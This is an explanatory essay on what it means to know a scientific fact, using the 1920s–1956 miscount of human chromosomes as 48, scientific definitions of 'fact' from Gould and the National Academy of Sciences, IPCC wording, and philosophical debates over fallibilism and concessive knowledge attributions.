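# What counts as knowing a fact: contextualist and Kantian accounts, and whether science's provisional notion of fact is adequate

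## What is a fact, and what does it take to know one?

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, who has it and how people come by it. One of its problems arises because scientists call many claims facts, while most of them also grant that new evidence could overturn a claim they now accept. If a claim might be overturned, it is not obvious that anyone knows it, or why it should be called a fact if nobody does.

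Contextualists hold that the standard for truly saying that someone knows something depends on the speaker's situation, and that it rises when more is at stake. If they are right, one speaker can truly say that a scientist knows something while another speaker, with more to lose, truly denies it, even though the scientist's evidence is the same. The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant held that people know things only as they appear to human senses in space and time, never as they are in themselves. His account raises the question of what scientific facts are facts about, which better evidence cannot answer.

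### Two uses of the word

In one use, a fact is something that is the case, whether or not anyone has found it out. If you flip a coin and never look at how it landed, there is still a fact about which side came up, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing such a fact is, and the encyclopedia's *Facts* (2007) lists three popular answers: a true proposition, a state of affairs that obtains, or an entity of its own kind in which objects have properties or stand in relations to one another. The choice matters a good deal in metaphysics but very little here, because on all three answers there are no false facts.

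In the other use, a fact is a claim that scientists in a field accept as so well supported that they rely on it without further argument. Official scientific definitions of "fact" mostly describe this use, and "established fact" is a clearer name for it. People establish claims at a particular time, with the instruments they have, and they make mistakes. So some facts, such as which side the coin landed on, have never been established, and some established facts are not facts in the plain sense because the scientists who accepted them were wrong.

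### What knowing requires

On the traditional analysis, a person knows that something is so if it is true, she believes it, and she has good grounds for believing it. Belief here means being sure, or close to it, not just thinking the claim more likely than its denial. The requirement of good grounds excludes lucky guesses. Someone who decides for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if she turns out to be right. Plato made a similar point in the *Theaetetus*, where a jury persuaded by a lawyer's clever talk reaches a true opinion but does not have knowledge.

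Few philosophers now think that truth, belief and good grounds are enough for knowledge, though most still accept that each is necessary. The American philosopher Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the same kind of case to the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, who wrote around 770. In Dharmottara's example, a thirsty traveller mistakes a mirage for water, but when he reaches the spot he happens to find water under a rock. He had reason to believe there was water there, but his belief was true only by luck. Philosophers have proposed many further conditions to rule out this sort of luck but have not agreed on one.

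Of the conditions for knowledge, truth matters most for the problem of scientific facts, because it is the one a person cannot check separately from her grounds for belief. Most epistemologists hold that nobody can know something false. In 2016, many people felt sure that Hillary Clinton would win the American presidential election, and some later said they had "known" it. Taken literally, that cannot be right, since she lost. Textbooks often treat the truth requirement as obvious. Some defenders argue that knowledge is a kind of success, like hitting a target. Others point out that "she knows that it is raining, but it isn't" sounds like a contradiction. Linguists call verbs like "know" factive.

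The main dissent comes from Hazlett, in *Factive Presupposition and the Truth Condition on Knowledge*. For decades doctors believed that stress caused ulcers, but in the 1980s evidence emerged that bacteria did. In one of Hazlett's best examples, a doctor in 1995 complains that she "learned" in medical school that stress causes ulcers, without seeming to misuse English. Hazlett concludes that "knows" and "learns" imply truth in most conversations but that their meaning does not guarantee it.

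Buckwalter (2014) tested this in *Factive Verbs and Protagonist Projection*. One item was the sentence "Everyone knew that stress caused ulcers", followed by a mention of the doctors who proved otherwise. Participants chose between two readings, "Everyone thought they knew" and "Everyone really did know". Buckwalter concluded from five experiments with paraphrasing tasks that such uses are not literal, and that speakers momentarily adopt the point of view of the people they are describing. Philosophers of language call this protagonist projection. A choice between two paraphrases is a crude test because it leaves no room for a reading in between. The truth condition does not depend on the result, however. Hazlett himself calls the condition plausible, and objects only to deriving it from how people use the word "know".

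Verbs also tie knowledge to facts in the plain sense. English, French and German have many verbs, such as "know", that require what follows them to be true, but no clear example of one that requires it to be false. *Facts, Factives, and Contrafactives* proposes an explanation: verbs like "know" take facts as their objects. A verb of the opposite kind would need false facts as its objects, and there are no false facts.

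### Forty-eight chromosomes

Chromosomes are the threadlike bodies in a cell's nucleus that carry the genes. Each species has a typical number, but human chromosomes proved hard to count. Ferguson-Smith (2015) reports in *History and evolution of cytogenetics* that late nineteenth-century estimates ran from 16 to 38, with most observers favouring 24. In 1912 Hans de Winiwarter counted 47 in testis cells and 48 in ovary cells.

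Theophilus Painter, who studied cells at the University of Texas, fixed the human chromosome number at 48. A physician at a state mental institution in Austin, where staff occasionally castrated patients, enabled him to preserve testis tissue within thirty seconds of the loss of its blood supply. Painter (1921), in *The Y-chromosome in mammals*, reported counts from 45 to 48, noted that the clearest cells so far had shown only 46, and put off a final figure until he had examined many more. In 1923 he settled on 48. Painter (1971), in *Chromosomes and Genes Viewed from a Perspective of Fifty Years of Research*, recalled that some cells had shown 46 but that his best one had shown 48. According to Ferguson-Smith, however, Painter noted in 1923 that the best cells showed only 46.

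Either way, other biologists adopted the figure. A 1925 book by the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan includes a drawing captioned "48 chromosomes" and credited to Painter, which the online archive UNSW Embryology reproduces. Textbooks gave the same number for three decades, and, according to Ferguson-Smith, at least forty studies confirmed it.

Then Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, in Lund, Sweden, improved the method of preparing the cells. They took lung cells from four human embryos and used the drug colchicine to accumulate cells in the middle of dividing. They put these in a weak solution for a minute or two to spread the chromosomes apart, then pressed them gently under glass to flatten them. In *The Chromosome Number of Man*, Tjio and Levan (1956) reported 46 chromosomes in all but 4 of the 265 cells they counted. They said this surprised them, as they had expected 48. They declined to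 announce that the human number was 46 until someone had recounted the chromosomes in the cells that give rise to sperm, and they could not entirely exclude the possibility that lung tissue regularly loses two chromosomes. Charles Ford and John Hamerton soon confirmed the count in dividing sex cells. Since about 1970, laboratories have been able to identify each human chromosome by the pattern of bands that stains produce on it.

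Carr (2020), in *Painter karyotype*, attributes the widespread miscount of human chromosomes as 48 to a narrowing in one pair, which made it look like two pairs joined end to end. *Counting human chromosomes before 1960* gives more weight to expectation, saying that researchers kept finding the 48 they had in mind until new preparations trained them to see differently. The two explanations are compatible, because expectation has most influence where the image is ambiguous. Tjio and Levan looked again at a photograph of human chromosomes in Cyril Darlington's 1953 book *The Facts of Life* and thought that it agreed better with 46 than with 48.

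### False, uncertain, fallibly supported, revisable

People who hear that biologists were wrong for thirty years often conclude that scientific claims are "uncertain" or "not really facts". They are conflating four properties that need to be considered separately.

A claim is false if things are not as it describes them, whatever evidence people have for it. The claim that humans normally have 48 chromosomes was already false in 1923, when it looked well supported.

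Uncertainty concerns a person's position toward a claim, and it comes in two forms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* distinguishes how sure someone feels from how sure her evidence entitles her to be. For example, John may feel certain that it is raining in Paris but have no reason to think so.

The support for a claim is fallible if it does not guarantee that the claim is true, though the claim may still be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* criticizes commentators on science for sometimes treating a theory that could be mistaken as if it must be. Even a belief in arithmetic can have fallible support. A child who accepts that 2 + 2 = 4 on the word of an unreliable teacher believes something that could not have been false, but the teacher could easily have given her a false belief instead. Most epistemologists think that all or nearly all human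 beliefs rest on fallible grounds and that people still know a great deal. Infallibilists, who hold that knowing requires a guarantee of truth, deny that both can be right.

Finally, a claim is revisable if those who accept it are prepared to withdraw or change it in light of new evidence. Someone can have no doubt about a claim today and still be ready to give it up next year.

Biologists in 1950 were sure that humans have 48 chromosomes, and biologists today are sure that the number is 46. Neither group had evidence that guaranteed its claim, and sufficiently striking new counts would have made either group reconsider. The evidence for 46 is much stronger, but that is a difference of degree. The only difference in kind is that the earlier claim is false, and a biologist in 1950 had no way to find that out independently of her evidence.

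Revision can also replace a truth with an error. A biologist might have published 46 as the human chromosome number in 1921, based on cells like the clearest ones Painter had seen, and then read T. C. Hsu's work in 1952. Hsu had grown human cells in culture, a newer method than slicing preserved tissue. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* reports that he found 48 chromosomes in all four of the skin cells he examined and in 91 of 124 spleen cells, and 46 in only 11 of the spleen cells. Given those figures and thirty years of agreement among her colleagues, the biologist would be reasonable to retract the correct number, because the evidence she has points to the wrong one.

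That biologist is imaginary, but something close to her case happened. After Tjio and Levan reached their conclusion, they learned that three colleagues, Eva Hansen-Melander, Yngve Melander and Stig Kullander, had studied embryonic liver cells the previous spring. The three had repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes and had stopped the work because they could not find all 48.

### What biologists knew in 1950

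In 1950, a biologist would have said she knew that a human cell has 48 chromosomes. Many studies supported her belief, so it was well founded. But she did not know it, because it was false. She did not know that the number was 46 either, because she did not believe it.

She still knew other facts about human chromosomes. In 1921 Painter had said that the number was beyond question between 45 and 48, which is correct. He had also identified the X and Y chromosomes in men, the finding he cared about most, and later work has upheld it. Biologists had good grounds for both claims. Only the exact figure was wrong. Biologists can be wrong about an established fact and still know a lot about the same subject, and cautious claims often hold up even when more precise ones turn out to be false.

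Biologists today say they know that the normal human chromosome number is 46. Some people have a different number; most people with Down syndrome have 47. If the normal number is 46 and the biologists' grounds are good enough, they are right to say they know it. Their confidence is not evidence, since the biologist of 1950 was just as confident. But they have better evidence than she did, gathered by methods that do not depend on one person's count of a crowded cell.

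### Three tests for a notion of fact

The chromosome case suggests three tests for a good notion of fact. The first is that calling a claim a fact must entitle other people to build on it without redoing the work. Ferguson-Smith describes how, in 1958, Marthe Gautier and her colleagues in Paris found an additional small chromosome in cells from children with Down syndrome. They could call it additional only because they took for granted that human cells normally have 46.

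The notion of a fact must also allow correction. Tjio and Levan published a human chromosome count that contradicted the textbooks, and within a few years almost everyone in their field had accepted it. If facts were by definition closed to challenge, their paper would automatically have counted as an error.

The notion must also separate what people know from what they merely believe, even when the belief is widespread and reasonable. Defining a fact as whatever the relevant experts accept does well on reliance and correction but fails this test. By that definition, it was a fact in 1950 that humans have 48 chromosomes and it is a fact now that they have 46, so the number changed in 1956 without any change in human cells.

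The first two tests conflict. The Lund group studying liver cells relied on the accepted count of 48 human chromosomes, so when they repeatedly counted 46, the correct number, they blamed their material and stopped. If every laboratory had treated the number as unsettled, the group might have published first. But if scientists treated every fact as unsettled, they would have to recount the chromosomes before each new experiment. The third test is difficult for a different reason, because it requires a distinction that biologists in 1950 could not have drawn. They could ask only whether their grounds were good enough, and they thought they were.

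## What does science mean when it calls something a fact?

Biologists in 1950 could ask only whether their grounds for the number 48 were good enough. When scientists define "fact", they usually make that the only test. The best-known definition comes from the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. Creationists, who hold that God made the basic kinds of living things separately, wanted American schools to give their view equal time with evolution, and Ronald Reagan had told an evangelical audience that evolution was "a scientific theory only". Gould replied in *Evolution as Fact and Theory* (1981), where he defined a scientific fact as something so well confirmed that "it would be perverse to withhold provisional assent".

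To assent to a claim is to accept it, which is more than rating it as probable. The assent is provisional because only logic and mathematics reach certainty, and in Gould's view only because they are not about the empirical world. Gould allowed that apples might start to rise tomorrow, but thought the possibility did not merit equal time in physics classrooms. The word "perverse" expresses a judgment that anyone who looked at the evidence and still withheld assent would be unreasonable, but it sets no threshold.

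In the same essay, Gould also calls facts "the world's data" and points out that they do not go away while scientists debate how to explain them. Apples kept falling when Einstein's theory of gravitation replaced Newton's. In this ordinary sense, a fact is whatever is the case. But an established fact can turn out to be false. The claim that humans have 48 chromosomes met Gould's definition for thirty years, until researchers found that the number is 46.

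### The Academy's changing wording

The US National Academy of Sciences, a society of elected scientists that advises the federal government, has defined "fact" several times, mostly for teachers. The glossary of its *Teaching About Evolution and the Nature of Science* (1998) defines a fact as "an observation that has been repeatedly confirmed". The accompanying chapter uses the chromosome count as its example of a fact that changed. It adds that scientific facts are often more susceptible to change than theories, and that this is one reason scientists do not use the word "fact" much.

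The glossary of the National Academy of Sciences' *Science and Creationism* (1999) keeps that definition and adds that people accept a fact as "true" for all practical purposes (the quotation marks are in the original). According to the glossary, truth in science is "never final", and scientists may modify or discard tomorrow what they accept as a fact today.

These glossary entries cover observations, so they do not obviously cover evolution, since nobody observed the whole history of life. The National Academy of Sciences therefore gave a broader meaning elsewhere in the 1998 book, where it addressed whether evolution is a fact or a theory. Scientists can also use "fact" for something they have tested or observed so often that they have no compelling reason to keep testing it or looking for examples. In this sense, the occurrence of evolution is a fact.

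The National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine revised the 1999 booklet as *Science, Evolution, and Creationism* (2008). In its preface, the two bodies' presidents and the committee's chair call evolution one of the most securely established scientific facts. A web version of the text, the National Academies' *Science and Religion*, rewords both meanings of "fact". A fact is typically an observation, measurement or other evidence that can be expected to occur in the same way under similar circumstances. This definition is based on expected future confirmations rather than the past confirmations in the 1998 glossary. The broader meaning now applies to a "scientific explanation", rather than the 1998 glossary's "something", that has passed so many tests that more would be pointless.

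The position on revision also changed. According to the 1999 version, any fact might be discarded tomorrow. According to the web version, scientists will keep refining their theories, but no new evidence will show that the Earth does not orbit the Sun or that living things are not made of cells. It is hard to hold both positions without weakening one, and philosophers still dispute whether any scientific facts are permanent.

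### Observations, repeated results and generalisations

Some of the variation arises because scientists use "fact" for claims of very different scope. The narrowest is a single observation, such as that this cell, under this microscope, appeared to contain 48 chromosomes. Scientists informally call this a fact, but the Academy's glossary requires repeated confirmation. A repeatable result is one that other people get when they do the same thing, such as watching bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. A well-supported generalisation goes far beyond what anyone has observed. The claim that all living things descend from common ancestors, for example, covers billions of years.

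A single observation may be wrong because the observer made a mistake or the instrument was faulty, and repetition is good at exposing both problems. It is much worse at exposing an error that everyone shares, as when a long run of studies confirmed the wrong count of 48 human chromosomes. A generalisation claims the most, but it can draw on largely independent kinds of evidence, so a mistake in one kind need not affect the others. Gould's case for evolution includes experiments on fruit flies, the shared bones in a rat's leg and a bat's wing, and fossils of reptiles that had two jaw joints at once, one reptilian and one mammalian.

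This explains the Academy's odd remark that facts are often less stable than theories. A confirmed observation may depend on a single technique, so a better one can overturn it, whereas a theory that many techniques support is harder to overturn. The remark applies only to facts in the sense of observations. The broader sense of "fact", which includes evolution, covers some of the most stable claims in science.

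### Why evolution can be both fact and theory

In everyday English, a theory is a guess, less certain than a fact, so calling evolution both would be a contradiction. Scientists use "theory" to mean a well-supported explanation of some part of nature. They can also call evolution a fact, because "fact" describes how well supported a claim is.

Gould reconciles them by dividing evolution into two claims. It is a fact that species descend from earlier species, and natural selection is a theory of how that happened. Darwin drew the same line in *The Descent of Man*, where he said he had two distinct aims, to show that species had not been separately created and to show that natural selection had been the chief agent of change. He allowed that he might have exaggerated the power of natural selection, but hoped he had at least helped to overthrow the belief in separate creations. In 1981 biologists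 were arguing about how much genetic change is random and whether species change gradually or in bursts, but none of them took this as a reason to doubt common descent.

One might object that common descent is itself an explanation, because people infer it from bones, fossils and genes rather than seeing it, as they see apples fall. Gould accepts this and replies that inference can be as secure as observation, since geologists, cosmologists and historians all work by inference from what the past has left behind. That reply is sound, but it means that whether people observe something or infer it doesn't determine whether it is a fact or a theory. The web version of the Academy's text fits this better than the 1998 glossary does. If an explanation can be a fact, common descent can be both a theory, because it explains why a bat's wing resembles a rat's leg, and an established fact, because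 the evidence for it is so strong.

### How the climate panel decides to drop its qualifiers

Most scientists never announce when a claim becomes an established fact. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, is unusual in having written rules for this. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules, which the scientists who wrote the sixth assessment also followed.

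Chapter teams first judge the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, they attach either a level of confidence or a measure of probability to the finding. Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and is not meant to be read as a probability. Likelihood terms express probabilities, with "likely" meaning at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The teams must also describe how they reached the judgment, so that others can trace it.

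There is one exemption. Where evidence and understanding are "overwhelming", authors may state a finding as a fact and leave out the qualifiers.

The main finding of the panel's sixth assessment of the physical science, from 2021, shows how this works. Allan, Arias and colleagues state in *Summary for Policymakers* that it is "unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land". Part of the evidence comes from temperature records, which show that the planet's surface was 1.09°C warmer in 2011–2020 than in 1850–1900. Studies that combine observations with climate models then estimate how much each possible cause contributed to the warming up to 2010–2019. The sun and volcanoes contributed between −0.1°C and +0.1°C, and the climate's own internal variations between −0.2°C and +0.2°C. The summary's best estimate for human activities is 1.07°C, with a range of 0.8°C to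 1.3°C. Further evidence comes from physical calculations of how much each gas and pollutant alters the Earth's energy balance and how strongly temperature responds.

Mastrandrea and colleagues regard evidence as most robust when several independent lines of high quality agree, as they do here. The ordinary procedure would have allowed a phrase such as "virtually certain". The 2021 assessment used the exemption instead, and in its Technical Summary Arias, Bellouin and colleagues call human influence on the climate system "now an established fact". The range given for the amount of warming, 0.8°C to 1.3°C, is only "likely", which leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the true figure lies outside it. The two judgements are consistent, because the estimate could be wrong by several tenths of a degree and people would still have warmed the planet, just as Painter was wrong about the exact number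 of chromosomes but right about the range.

Earlier assessments were more cautious. McSweeney (2021) lists their wording in *IPCC*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief. In 1995 the panel found that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence". The panel called it "likely" in 2001 and "very likely" in 2007 that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and "extremely likely" in 2013 that human influence had been the dominant cause of warming since the middle of the twentieth century. The move to "unequivocal" largely reflects a steady gain in certainty, but the 2021 headline also claims less than the 2013 one, since it does not say that human influence was the dominant cause. Arias and colleagues go further and call it unequivocal that human influence is the main driver of many of the observed changes.

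Governments also influenced the wording, because their delegates approve the summary line by line. According to McSweeney, who draws on an independent reporting service, Luxembourg's delegates proposed "unequivocal", several countries supported them, and Saudi Arabia, China and India objected before Saudi Arabia accepted a compromise. Most of the delegations on record favoured the stronger word. The climate scientist Ed Hawkins, one of the panel's authors, called the result a statement of fact and told reporters that "we cannot be any more certain". The evidence for the finding comes from the chapters of the main report, which scientists wrote, and does not depend on the delegates' bargaining.

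A more serious worry, raised by Mastrandrea and colleagues, is that groups of experts tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down a private judgment before any discussion. That would have been good advice for the people counting chromosomes. Recording judgments first protects against deference, but not against a fault in a method that every author trusts.

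### Where the provisional attitude came from

Scientists did not always expect their results to be temporary. The historian Lorraine Daston describes how nineteenth-century scientists hoped for permanent achievements, and how those hopes shifted as theories kept being overturned. Many came to think that observations, at least, would last. In 1887 astronomers meeting in Paris agreed to photograph the entire sky so that astronomers in the distant future could compare it with the sky of their own time. This trust in observations over theories is almost the reverse of the view the Academy expressed in 1998.

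The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce named the newer attitude fallibilism in the 1890s. He had worked for about thirty years for the US Coast Survey, where he measured the force of gravity with pendulums, and he knew that repeated measurements never agree exactly. But he argued more broadly that all reasoning about the world resembles judging a whole collection from a sample. Because a sample can mislead, he concluded that reasoning can never give us absolute certainty, exactness or universality.

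Peirce thought that doubt needs a reason, just as belief does, so he did not conclude that people should doubt everything. He thought a philosopher who claims to doubt what she in fact believes is only pretending. Gould's "provisional assent" likewise means that scientists accept a claim fully until something gives them reason to reconsider it. Peirce defined truth as what investigators would eventually agree on if they carried inquiry far enough, so a whole generation of them could agree on something false.

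The Austrian philosopher Karl Popper extended the idea to observations in *Logik der Forschung* (1934), later translated as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He famously claimed that scientists can never prove a theory but can falsify one, and Gould uses this claim against the creationists. To falsify a theory, though, scientists need an observation statement that contradicts it, and Popper thought these statements were uncertain too. Even "here is a glass of water" goes beyond what anyone sees, because calling something glass or water implies how it would behave in countless other circumstances.

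Popper concluded that scientists accept observation statements by decision, when they see no point in testing them further. Anyone who doubts a statement can reopen it by deriving something new from it and testing that. Popper compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders never reach solid ground, but stop when the piles are firm enough to carry the structure. He also compared the decision to a jury's verdict, which settles a question of fact by an agreed procedure and which a higher court can set aside.

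Popper said that experience prompts scientists' decisions but denied that it justifies them. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer objected that this concedes too little to experience. If seeing a glass of water gives someone no reason to believe that it is there, her decision to believe it looks arbitrary. If it does give her a reason, that reason can be good without being conclusive. Ayer's view fits the scientific definitions better, because Gould would have no ground for calling a refusal to assent "perverse" if observations gave people no reason to believe anything.

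Popper studied the logic of accepting a fact, while Ludwik Fleck, a Polish physician and microbiologist, studied how scientists come to accept one. His *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact*, published in German in 1935, traces the history of the Wassermann reaction, a blood test for syphilis that August von Wassermann and his colleagues introduced in 1906. They mixed patients' blood serum with extracts of syphilitic organs, hoping to detect substances specific to the disease. At first the test for antibodies was positive in only about 15 to 20% of people known to have syphilis. Over the next few years many laboratories adjusted the quantities, the reagents and how they read the results, and the figure rose to between 70 and 90%. Meanwhile researchers found that extracts of healthy organs worked too, so Wassermann's explanation was wrong.

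The story partly supports Gould, because the link between the reaction and syphilis survived the collapse of the theory that had led people to look for it. But the link was not readily observable in 1906, and it became dependable only after a community of specialists had learned how to produce it. Fleck called such a community a "thought collective" and its shared training and assumptions a "thought style". He also observed that those involved later remembered the work as more direct than it had been.

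Fleck described a fact as a resistance that thinkers run into, not as something scientists simply make up, as some readers have taken him to mean. Chemists may choose to set the atomic weight of oxygen at 16, but they cannot then choose the weight of hydrogen, which comes out at about 1.008. The Wassermann case supports his view, since no amount of adjustment would have made the test useful if syphilis had no effect on the blood. The chromosome count shows that a thought style can also hide resistance, at least for a while.

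### Must an established fact be true?

When a scientist calls a claim an established fact, she judges that the evidence makes it unreasonable not to accept it, she is willing to build on it without checking it again, and she accepts that strong contrary evidence would oblige her to reopen it. How strong the original evidence must be is mostly unstated. People in the field must judge what counts as "perverse", "compelling" or "overwhelming", and few fields have a numerical rule like the five-sigma standard for discoveries in particle physics.

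The definitions also don't require a fact to be true. The Academy came closest in 1999, but it put the word "true" in quotation marks. One could conclude that "fact" in science refers to a claim's standing among scientists. In that case, it was an established fact in 1950 that humans have 48 chromosomes, and that fact was false. Or one could say that "fact" keeps its ordinary meaning and the definitions only tell scientists when they are entitled to use the word. Biologists in 1950 were then entitled to call the number 48 a fact, but they were mistaken. The Academy wrote in 1998 that the number "was held as a scientific fact", which fits either reading.

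The two readings agree about the cells and about the biologists, so the choice between them is partly a choice of words. But the first can obscure the fact that scientists who accept a claim accept it as true. Nobody can sensibly accept that human cells have 46 chromosomes while adding that the number is really something else. A scientist who asserts the claim is asserting that it is true, even though its truth is not among the conditions that entitle her to assert it.

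Popper's jury illustrates the difference. A guilty verdict means that the defendant did it, but the evidence and the procedure entitle the jury to return it. Jurors who do everything right can still convict an innocent woman, and her conviction is valid until a court overturns it, even though she was innocent the whole time. In the same way, a claim can meet every condition that Gould and the Academy set for a fact and still not be known, because it is false. To get from "this is an established fact" to "we know this", one must add either that the claim is true or, as the philosopher John Norton has proposed for science, that knowledge does not require truth.

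## Can we know something that may later be revised?

A biologist who says humans normally have 46 chromosomes has excellent evidence, but the evidence does not logically guarantee that she is right. Fallibilists say she can know it anyway, and infallibilists deny this.

In 1981 the philosopher Richard Feldman stated fallibilism as the claim that a person can know something without logically conclusive evidence for it. In Stewart Cohen's 1988 version, a person can know a claim on the basis of a reason that makes it only probable, provided it is probable enough. Norton (2026) quotes both in *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* and thinks that most fallibilists still require what a person knows to be true, and mean only that she could have had equally good evidence and been wrong.

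By contrast, Climenhaga, in *A Cumulative Case Argument for Infallibilism*, holds that a person knows a claim only if it is certain for her. However sure she feels, certainty requires at least that her evidence give the claim a probability of 1, and no amount of counting chromosomes can do that.

Scientists can withdraw a true claim as well as a false one. If biologists know that the human chromosome number is 46, then it is 46, and anyone who later withdraws the claim will be making a mistake, perhaps a reasonable one. So it is consistent to say that biologists know this claim and might one day revise it, but not that they know it and it is false. Scientists usually want to say that they know a claim but that it *might* be false, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes sense.

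### "She knows it, but it might be false"

In *Elusive knowledge*, the American philosopher David Lewis (1996) thought it sounds contradictory to claim to know something while admitting that one cannot eliminate a possibility in which it is false. He asked fallibilists, who accept such claims, to listen afresh to the sentence "He knows, yet he has not eliminated all possibilities of error." But he thought the alternative was worse, because if every possibility of error counts, including drugs in the tap water and conspiracies to deceive, then people know next to nothing. Lewis said he would choose fallibilism if he had to, but he tried to avoid the choice by letting the context settle which possibilities a speaker may ignore.

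Patrick Rysiew named such sentences "concessive knowledge attributions" in 2001, because the speaker attributes knowledge while conceding a chance of error. They are a problem for fallibilists only if they really are contradictory and express what fallibilists believe. Fallibilists have denied each of these claims.

Jason Stanley (2005) accepted that sentences such as "I know it, but it might be false" are mostly false, but denied that they express fallibilism. In everyday speech, "it might be false" means roughly that what the speaker knows does not rule out its being false. If a biologist knows that humans have 46 chromosomes, her knowledge rules out 48, so the two halves of her sentence conflict. Fallibilism, however, concerns her evidence. Her photographs and stained cells do not logically exclude another number, even when she knows that the number is 46. A fallibilist can therefore reject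 the sentence and still accept that she knows the number on evidence that does not guarantee it.

Stanley's reply preserves fallibilism, but it means scientists could not truly say of anything they know that it might be wrong. Worsnip (2015), in *Possibly False Knowledge*, gives a reason to doubt that "it might be false" implies "I don't know it". He imagines a scientist who has just made a breakthrough and says she believes she now knows what causes electromagnetic radiation, but that some future scientist may always show she was wrong. This sounds sensible, though it would sound bad if she dropped "I believe" and said outright that she knows. If the implication held, her original statement would amount to "I believe I know, but I don't", which is much odder than what she said.

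Worsnip's explanation is that a speaker who asserts something invites her listeners to set aside the possibilities in which it is false. Once she has said that she knows the cause, the conversation covers only situations in which she is right, so she cannot truly add that she might be wrong. Saying that she *believes* she knows does not set those possibilities aside. On this account, the conflict comes from asserting that one knows, and a scientist can know something that might, for her, be false, though she cannot truly say both things together.

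Trent Dougherty and Patrick Rysiew defend fallibilism more boldly in *Clarity about Concessive Knowledge Attributions*. They argue that a sentence like "I know it, but it's possible that it's false" can be true and is only odd to say. In their view, something is possible for a person if her evidence leaves it a probability above zero. Since people know many things on evidence that leaves some chance of error, such sentences are often true. They sound odd because people rarely mention a possibility unless they have some reason to take it seriously. Mentioning one therefore suggests that the speaker has real doubts, while claiming to know suggests that she has none.

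Speakers often convey more than their words mean. A referee who writes only that a philosopher has wonderful handwriting conveys that the philosopher is not much good. Dougherty and Rysiew add that the oddity disappears in the right setting. A fan who knows her team is going to lose but keeps watching just in case is not confused.

Stoutenburg's *Concessive Knowledge Attributions Cannot Be Explained Pragmatically* applies a standard test to this kind of explanation. A speaker can normally cancel what she implies without saying. Someone who says "I don't like Zeke" can add that she doesn't dislike him either, and her listeners will understand. But if she says "I know that the bank will be open, but it might close before I get there", adding "and I really do know that the bank will be open" makes it sound worse. Stoutenburg concludes that the original sentence is a genuine contradiction.

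The test counts against a simple version of the explanation, but Dougherty and Rysiew have an answer. The speaker has raised a realistic possibility of error, and repeating that she knows does not withdraw it. To withdraw it, she would have to say that the chance of error is too small to take seriously. A biologist who says "I know the number is 46, though of course no evidence makes an error logically impossible" may sound pedantic, but she does not seem to contradict herself.

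Jessica Brown's *Fallibilism* (2018) defends fallibilism against a revival of infallibilism and offers an explanation that suits this case. As Stoutenburg reports it, Brown thinks that people use "knows" to signal that, for practical purposes, listeners can ignore very unlikely ways of being wrong. Mentioning a relevant risk in the same sentence undoes the signal, which is why the sentence usually sounds bad, but mentioning a remote risk need not undo it. In Brown's example, Alice says she knows that Charlie will get to the theatre on time, and Belinda replies that aliens may have abducted him. Alice can admit that she cannot rule this out and still say that she knows.

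Stoutenburg replies that Alice may not be treating abduction by aliens as a real possibility, and so may have conceded nothing. When the possibility is plainly real, such as Charlie being kidnapped by his bookie, he thinks the sentence is contradictory again. But fallibilists most need the cases in between, where the speaker thinks the chance of error is tiny but not zero. Scientists who say that any result could in principle be overturned are usually in that position.

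The argument from how sentences sound is also weakened by comparisons that count against infallibilism. In *Knowledge and Certainty*, Stanley (2008) points out that "everything anyone knows is true" sounds trivial, but "everything I know is certain to be true" does not. Similarly, after "I know that Bill came to the party", it is redundant to add "In fact, he did", but not to add that it is certain he came. Stanley grants that "I know it, though it isn't certain" sounds odd, but attributes this to the rules for asserting things rather than to the meaning of "know".

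Philosophers have not settled the matter. *Concessive Knowledge Attributions and Fallibilism* finds faults in Stanley's reply and in Dougherty and Rysiew's, but still holds that fallibilists need not worry. *Epistemic Possibility, Concessive Knowledge Attributions, and Fallibilism* (2023) rejects both Worsnip's explanation and the idea that the contradiction lies only in what speakers suggest. It treats the contradiction as real, but accepts that a person's basis for knowing something need not entail it. So a philosopher can agree with Lewis about the sentence and still keep the part of fallibilism that matters most for science, that inconclusive evidence can be enough for knowledge.

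### A hundred claims at 99%

Cohen required evidence that makes a claim "sufficiently probable". Suppose this means at least 99% probable, and that a scientist knows a hundred claims, each with a probability of exactly 99%. If the claims are independent, so that an error in one has no bearing on the others, the probability that two of them are both true is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, which is already below the threshold. The probability that all hundred are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

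This conflicts with a natural principle about knowledge that philosophers call closure. If someone knows several things and correctly deduces something else from them, it seems that she knows that too. So if the scientist knows each of her hundred claims and deduces that all of them are true, closure implies that she knows this too. But her evidence makes it more likely than not that at least one is false, and it is very strange to say that she knows something her evidence makes improbable.

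A higher threshold only postpones the problem. At 99.9%, the figure falls back to 37% after a thousand claims. Climenhaga imagines a carefully researched book that makes a thousand independent claims, each 99% probable. The probability that the book contains no errors is about 0.00004, so its author sensibly admits in the preface that it probably contains some.

The exact numbers depend on the claims being independent, and scientific claims often are not. If a hundred claims all rest on one technique, they may all be true or all be false, and then the probability that all are true could be as high as 99%. It can also be zero, as in a lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, where each ticket has a 99% probability of losing but they cannot all lose. Henry Kyburg first described this problem. Harman (1973) concludes in *Thought* that a rule of accepting whatever is more than 99% probable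 would lead people to accept claims that contradict one another.

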